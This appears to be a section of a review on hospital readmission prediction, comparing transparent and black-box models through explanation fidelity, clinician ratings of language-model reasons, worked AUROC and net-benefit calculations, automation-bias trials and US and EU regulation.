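A better check is to run the explanation method on a model whose workings are known. In one example, Naylor and colleagues compared the words that SHAP and LIME picked out with the true top words in a logistic regression. SHAP missed one word and added one that didn't belong, while LIME got only two right. Yet LIME scored almost the same as the true explanation (0.00195 against 0.00192, where lower is better) on infidelity, a common measure of how well an explanation predicts changes in the model's output. A good score on such a measure is weak evidence that an explanation has picked out the right words. Failing the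 check on a regression is a good reason to choose another method, although a method that passes may still fail on a transformer.

### Clinicians' ratings of written reasons

Zhu and colleagues had five clinicians review 100 predictions, 25 for each combination of outcome and data. The clinicians also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, the reasons given by the best language model for each task.

| Prediction | Accuracy and safety | Reasoning and completeness | Clarity and usefulness |
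|---|---|---|---|
| Death, structured data | 3.41 | 4.14 | 4.03 |
| Readmission, structured data | 3.60 | 4.30 | 4.05 |
| Death, notes | 4.30 | 4.60 | 4.65 |
| Readmission, notes | 2.80 | 3.93 | 3.13 |

The reasons given for readmission predictions from notes got the lowest ratings on all three scales, although the model that wrote them had an AUROC of 0.876 on that task. With 25 cases, the 2.80 rating has a margin of error of about 0.6, so chance is unlikely to explain its gap from the 4.30 rating for death predictions.

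A model can rank patients well and still give poor reasons, because ranking only requires higher scores for the patients who return to the hospital. If it rates nearly everyone as high-risk, its explanations must support a high risk for many patients who will stay well. In 17 of the 60 false alarms (28%), at least one clinician found that the reasons contradicted the record or included something that wasn't in it, such as an illness the patient didn't have. The clinicians found no such errors in the 15 correct alarms.

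This suggests that written reasons can be useful even if they aren't faithful. A clinician who checks them against the chart could dismiss some false alarms because the reasons contain invented facts. However, the clinicians in the study knew what had happened to each patient and may have looked harder for mistakes when the prediction was wrong. Fifteen correct alarms are also too few to show that such errors are rare among them, and checking the chart would not have exposed 43 of the 60 false alarms, because their reasons contained no factual errors.

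The ratings measure whether the reasons were medically sound, not whether they produced the prediction. A deletion test can check whether they did. If a model cites missed dialysis as a reason for the invented patient's 40% risk, but still predicts 40% after a tester removes every mention of it, the missed dialysis had little effect on her score.

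## What clinicians gain and lose by choosing transparency

A clinician can check a transparent model's calculation, but a black box may rank patients slightly better. A hospital that chooses the transparent model may miss some patients the black box would have found, and the harm depends on how many it misses and how much follow-up would have helped them. The benefit of transparency depends on whether clinicians make better decisions with a model they can read, and experiments on this have had mixed results.

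### What an accuracy gap means for 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients, 200 of whom will be readmitted within 30 days, and its nurses have time for 200 follow-up calls. If they called patients at random, they would reach about 40 of the patients who will be readmitted.

To estimate how many a model would find, assume that the risk scores of both groups follow normal curves of the same width. The curve for readmitted patients lies *d* standard deviations higher. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve below *x*, then:

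AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find *d* from the AUROC. For an AUROC of 0.70, *d* is √2 × 0.524, or 0.742. For 0.74, it is √2 × 0.643, or 0.910.
2. Find the cut-off *t* that puts exactly 200 patients on the list, by solving 200 × [1 − Φ(*t* − *d*)] + 800 × [1 − Φ(*t*)] = 200.
3. Read off the first term, which is the number of readmitted patients on the list.

| | Random calls | AUROC 0.70 | AUROC 0.74 |
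|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off *t* | – | 1.024 | 1.074 |
| Readmitted patients called | 40 | 78 | 87 |
| Other patients called | 160 | 122 | 113 |

The more accurate model finds nine more patients. A gap of 0.04 is about the largest reported in earlier sections between logistic regression and boosted trees on the same structured data, and each 0.01 corresponds to two or three patients. The hospital could also make up the difference by having the nurses make about 233 calls instead of 200, which would bring the weaker model to 87 patients.

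Real scores don't follow normal curves exactly, but we can test the formula on the Mayo Clinic data. With that model's AUROC of 0.796 and a readmission rate of 16.3%, the formula predicts that 43% of the top fifth of patients would return, and 43% did. For the top 5%, it predicts 64%, but 74% returned. The formula therefore works well for a list of the top fifth of patients and less well for a very short list.

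At a Taiwanese hospital, Po and colleagues compared a logistic regression with a random forest, both using only age band, sex, length of stay, diagnosis group and discharge destination. The regression had an AUROC of 0.806 and the forest 0.816. Their AUPRCs differed more (0.541 and 0.593), so the forest may have done better among the patients it ranked as highest-risk. The hospital's existing rule for flagging high-risk patients had an AUROC of 0.527, so replacing it with either model would matter far more than the choice between them.

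A model with a higher AUROC won't necessarily find more patients at the threshold a hospital uses. In one of the New York tests by Liu and colleagues, 231 patients returned to the emergency department and were admitted. The language model had a higher AUROC than the boosted trees (0.743 against 0.724) but identified fewer of these patients (164 against 172). Each model also found at least 30 patients that the other missed.

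### From patients found to readmissions prevented

Finding a patient helps only if the follow-up works. *Electronic Health Record Interventions to Reduce Risk of Hospital Readmissions* combines 116 randomized trials with 204,523 participants. Across these trials, interventions that used the electronic record cut 30-day readmissions by 17%. *Assessing the impact of intermediate care interventions on healthcare and patient-related outcomes*, an overview of earlier reviews, reports reductions of 28% for telephone follow-up, 9% to 22% for nurse-led programmes, and 9% for virtual wards, which monitor patients at home. The table applies three of these figures to the 200 calls.

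| Reduction in readmissions among patients called | Prevented, random calls | Prevented, AUROC 0.70 | Prevented, AUROC 0.74 | Gain from the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 4 | 7 | 8 | about 1 |
| 17% | 7 | 13 | 15 | about 1.5 |
| 28% | 11 | 22 | 24 | about 2.5 |

At the middle estimate, using the model with the 0.04 higher AUROC prevents one or two more readmissions per 1,000 discharges. The less accurate model would provide the same benefit if the hospital's calls prevented 19% of readmissions instead of 17%.

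These estimates may be too optimistic for the patients a model would select. *Transitional care for the highest risk patients* describes a randomized trial in Singapore of 840 patients who had a LACE score of at least 10 and two or more unscheduled readmissions in the previous 90 days. Half received follow-up from a multidisciplinary team and an early clinic visit. They were more satisfied with their care, but their readmissions did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The researchers conclude that help starting after discharge has at most a small benefit for such patients, and suggest starting it at admission.

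Other programmes have also had disappointing results. *Evaluation of a Transitional Care Program After Hospitalization for Heart Failure* (Baecker, Meyers and colleagues, 2020) followed 26,128 patients in a Californian health system and found that those who received a case manager's call within seven days did not have a lower readmission rate. The study was observational, so the patients who got calls may have differed from the others in ways that hid a benefit. Lee and colleagues cite a randomized trial of telehealth support for people with advanced cancer, in which 27.7% of one group and 29.2% of the other were readmitted, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

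A nurse's call can't prevent some of the returns a model predicts, because the hospital has already booked them. In the Taiwanese data, 81% of the patients in the highest of four risk groups returned within 30 days. But the most influential input was a category for planned admissions and discharges, and 74% of the patients in that category came back. When Po and colleagues excluded those patients and retrained the forest, its AUROC fell from 0.816 to 0.726. They did not repeat this check for the regression.

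The most direct evidence would come from a trial that assigned some wards to a transparent model and others to a black box, then counted readmissions. A limited search found no such trial. The Singapore trial used a transparent score to select only high-scoring patients, so it tested the follow-up programme rather than the score. Po and colleagues hid their model's predictions from clinicians, and Adisa lists a randomized trial as future work.

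### Net benefit

AUROC takes no account of what a false alarm costs. Net benefit does, by subtracting unnecessary interventions from useful ones:

net benefit = TP / *n* − (FP / *n*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Here TP is the number of flagged patients who return, FP is the number of flagged patients who don't, and *n* is the total number of patients. The threshold *p* is the risk at which the hospital considers the intervention just worthwhile. A threshold of 30% means that three useful interventions justify seven unnecessary ones, so each unnecessary one cancels 3/7 of the benefit of a useful one.

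Suppose the hospital replaces the 200 calls with home visits by a nurse and sets *p* at 30%. If the predicted risks are accurate, the last patient on either model's list has a risk close to 30%, so the lists can stay the same. The net benefits are:

- AUROC 0.70: (78 − 122 × 3/7) / 1,000 = 0.026
- AUROC 0.74: (87 − 113 × 3/7) / 1,000 = 0.039

Visiting nobody has a net benefit of zero, and visiting 200 patients at random has a net benefit of −0.029. The difference of 0.013 between the models is equivalent to finding 13 more patients who would be readmitted per 1,000 discharges, with no extra unnecessary visits.

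For a cheap intervention, such as an automated text message, the hospital might set *p* at 10% and not limit how many patients receive it. The two models would then have net benefits of 0.118 and 0.123, compared with 0.111 for messaging everyone. The gap between the models shrinks to 0.005 because both would flag most patients. A few points of AUROC therefore matter more when the intervention is expensive.

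Differences in AUROC also matter more, in relative terms, when the outcome is rare. Suppose 200 patients in 10,000 have the outcome and the hospital can still help only 200. Under the same assumptions, the model with an AUROC of 0.70 would find about 18 of the patients with the outcome and the other model about 24, a gain of nearly a third, compared with about an eighth in the first example.

Net benefit is an imperfect guide to buying a model because it counts every readmitted patient on the follow-up list as a success, whether or not the follow-up helps. It also depends on calibration, so a model that overestimates risk can do worse than no model even if it ranks patients well. Po and colleagues found that their model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or nobody at thresholds from 5% to 50%. To choose between two models, a buyer needs to calculate net benefit for both on the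 hospital's own patients.

### Catching the model's mistakes

A readable model might help clinicians notice when a prediction is wrong. The best-known test of this idea is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments and nearly always the same predictions.

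People who saw the two-input model's weights were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box. The researchers also included a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment, which the model overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see that weight corrected the error less than people who couldn't.

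Participants who saw the readable model probably did worse because its weights distracted them from how unusual the apartment was. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the readable model's disadvantage essentially disappeared. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those with the readable model corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had in the first two experiments. The eight-input model with visible weights gave the worst results on several measures, which is a reason not to show clinicians dozens of curves at the bedside.

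These participants were not clinicians, and a bad price estimate harmed nobody. But clinicians have also missed errors, even when an explanation pointed to them. University of Michigan IHPI's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues. In the trial, 457 hospital clinicians judged the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. The researchers then showed them predictions from a normal model and from deliberately biased ones, with or without an image that highlighted what the model had used.

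| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Some of the explanations made the fault visible, for example by highlighting low bone density as the basis for a diagnosis in patients over 80. Even so, the explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a moderate benefit or a small harm remains possible. The trial tested post-hoc explanations of images, and a points score might be easier to check.

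Some newer results are more favourable. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

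Part of that advantage probably came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave step-by-step reasons and 75% when it did not. When the researchers kept only the cases where the advice was equally correct in every format, the reasons had no significant effect, but this also removed the cases where the help might have mattered most. The reasons still showed an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

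The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists find and correct errors, but their figures give little support for this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasons and 30.6% with the standard output. With a list of five possible diagnoses, 80% followed the wrong first choice.

Experience seems to give clinicians some protection against misleading AI explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Written explanations made laypeople more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students were more easily misled. According to DHInsights'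 *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the physicians improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their confidence matched their accuracy better when they saw explanations, which could help them decide when to ask a colleague.

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. Most of the 45 studies used images or videos, only three concerned triage or risk assessment, and only two took place in real clinical settings. In a typical result from *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically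 impactful?*, AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%.

Another approach is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who were deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. Hiding inaccurate predictions led to fewer errors than showing them, but clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed it. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A discharge tool that withholds a score should therefore tell the team to assess the patient themselves.

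To catch a wrong input, such as an emergency visit missing from the record, clinicians mainly need to see the inputs, which a black box with readable features can also display. A score like LACE has the advantage of showing them what the correction does. Adding one emergency visit would raise the invented patient's score from 10 to 11 and her expected risk from about 12% to 14%. The software should also flag missing or unusual values, because the apartment experiments suggest that people overlook them.

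### Matching a reason to an action

A model's reasons could make up for a small loss of accuracy if they helped nurses choose the right kind of follow-up. In the example above, the effect of the calls would only have to rise from 17% to 19% to offset the loss. Nurses who saw "missed dialysis" as a reason could arrange transport to the invented patient's next session, but "Charlson score of 2" wouldn't help them choose a follow-up.

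Clinicians respond to reasons given in clinical terms. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested a tool with 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience ordering blood products before surgery. Each made a decision, saw the tool's advice and decided again. The researchers measured how far the decisions moved towards the advice, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (full agreement).

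| | Result only | Result with SHAP | Result with SHAP and a clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior doctors | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Senior doctors changed their minds much more when they saw a clinical explanation. But this measures whether they agreed with the tool, not whether their decisions were right. If the tool's advice were wrong, an explanation that persuaded doctors to follow it would do harm.

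Acting on the reason for a high score will also not necessarily help the patient. Adisa proposes showing discharge teams a SHAP chart with suggested actions, such as a medication review for patients who take many drugs. But the number of drugs may raise the score only because sicker patients take more drugs, in which case stopping one might do nothing or cause harm. Adisa did not test the suggestions with clinicians. Transparent models have the same problem, because their weights also reflect patterns rather than causes.

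*Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with cardiovascular staff about three kinds of explanation for a heart failure warning system. The staff liked SHAP best but wanted the other two available for difficult cases. One of those, the counterfactual explanation, describes how a patient's data would have to differ for the prediction to change. The researchers warn against using these changes directly as treatment steps, since they may be medically impossible or unsafe.

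None of these studies measured whether showing the reasons for a prediction led to better follow-up. A hospital could test this by giving every nurse the same list of patients but showing the reasons to only half of the nurses, then comparing the help patients received and how many returned to the hospital.

### Contesting a score

Clinicians may look at an explanation only when they disagree with the score. An HIV clinician quoted in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* would open the explanation if the tool rated a patient as high-risk and the clinician thought the risk was lower, but probably not if they agreed with the tool. Clinicians who use explanations this way can settle disagreements with the model, but the explanations won't help them catch errors they share with it.

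This also requires the clinician to have an independent opinion. In the skin study described by Columbia DBMI, people deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before making their own judgement, and physicians deferred especially when the answer came with an explanation. This finding and the third apartment experiment give hospitals good reason to ask clinicians for their own estimate before showing them the score, whether the model is transparent or black-box.

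A clinician who disagrees with a transparent model can point to the input or weight responsible, but one who disagrees with a black box can object only to the result, because a post-hoc explanation may not reflect how the model reached it. Clinicians can also be wrong. The psychiatrists who predicted readmission from Boston discharge notes, for example, did no better than guessing. A hospital should therefore record why staff override a score and later check what happened to those patients.

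### Repairing the model locally

The case for transparency is stronger for the people who maintain a model than for those who use it on a busy ward. Maintainers have time to inspect the model, and one correction can help every later patient. With an additive model, a team could find and correct faults such as the pneumonia model's asthma pattern and the reversed oxygen curve in Boston and Dresden.

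This evidence comes from individual cases, not from experiments that compared how many faults two teams found. Some faults don't show up in any model's weights. Po and colleagues first reported a readmission rate of 9.7%, then discovered that they had counted only returns on days 15 to 30. The correct rate was 20.8%. They found the mistake by checking the raw data fields, which is necessary for both transparent and black-box models.

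### What the law requires

US law doesn't require hospitals to use transparent models, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. In guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration asks developers to describe details such as the software's inputs, logic and validation in plain language. A short points score can meet the review condition more easily than a transformer, but it must also meet the exemption's other conditions.

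Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required certified health-record systems that come with a predictive model to give users information about the model, including its purpose, training data, validation and known risks. This information describes the model as a whole and does not explain each patient's score. In December 2025, the government proposed removing these requirements, so a buyer should check whether they still apply and ask for the information in the contract either way.

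The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or part of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and must provide instructions that let users interpret the output and understand its accuracy and limits. The original law applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028, so buyers need to confirm the current date.

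European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions made solely by automated processing. That right may not cover a readmission score, because a clinician usually makes the final decision.
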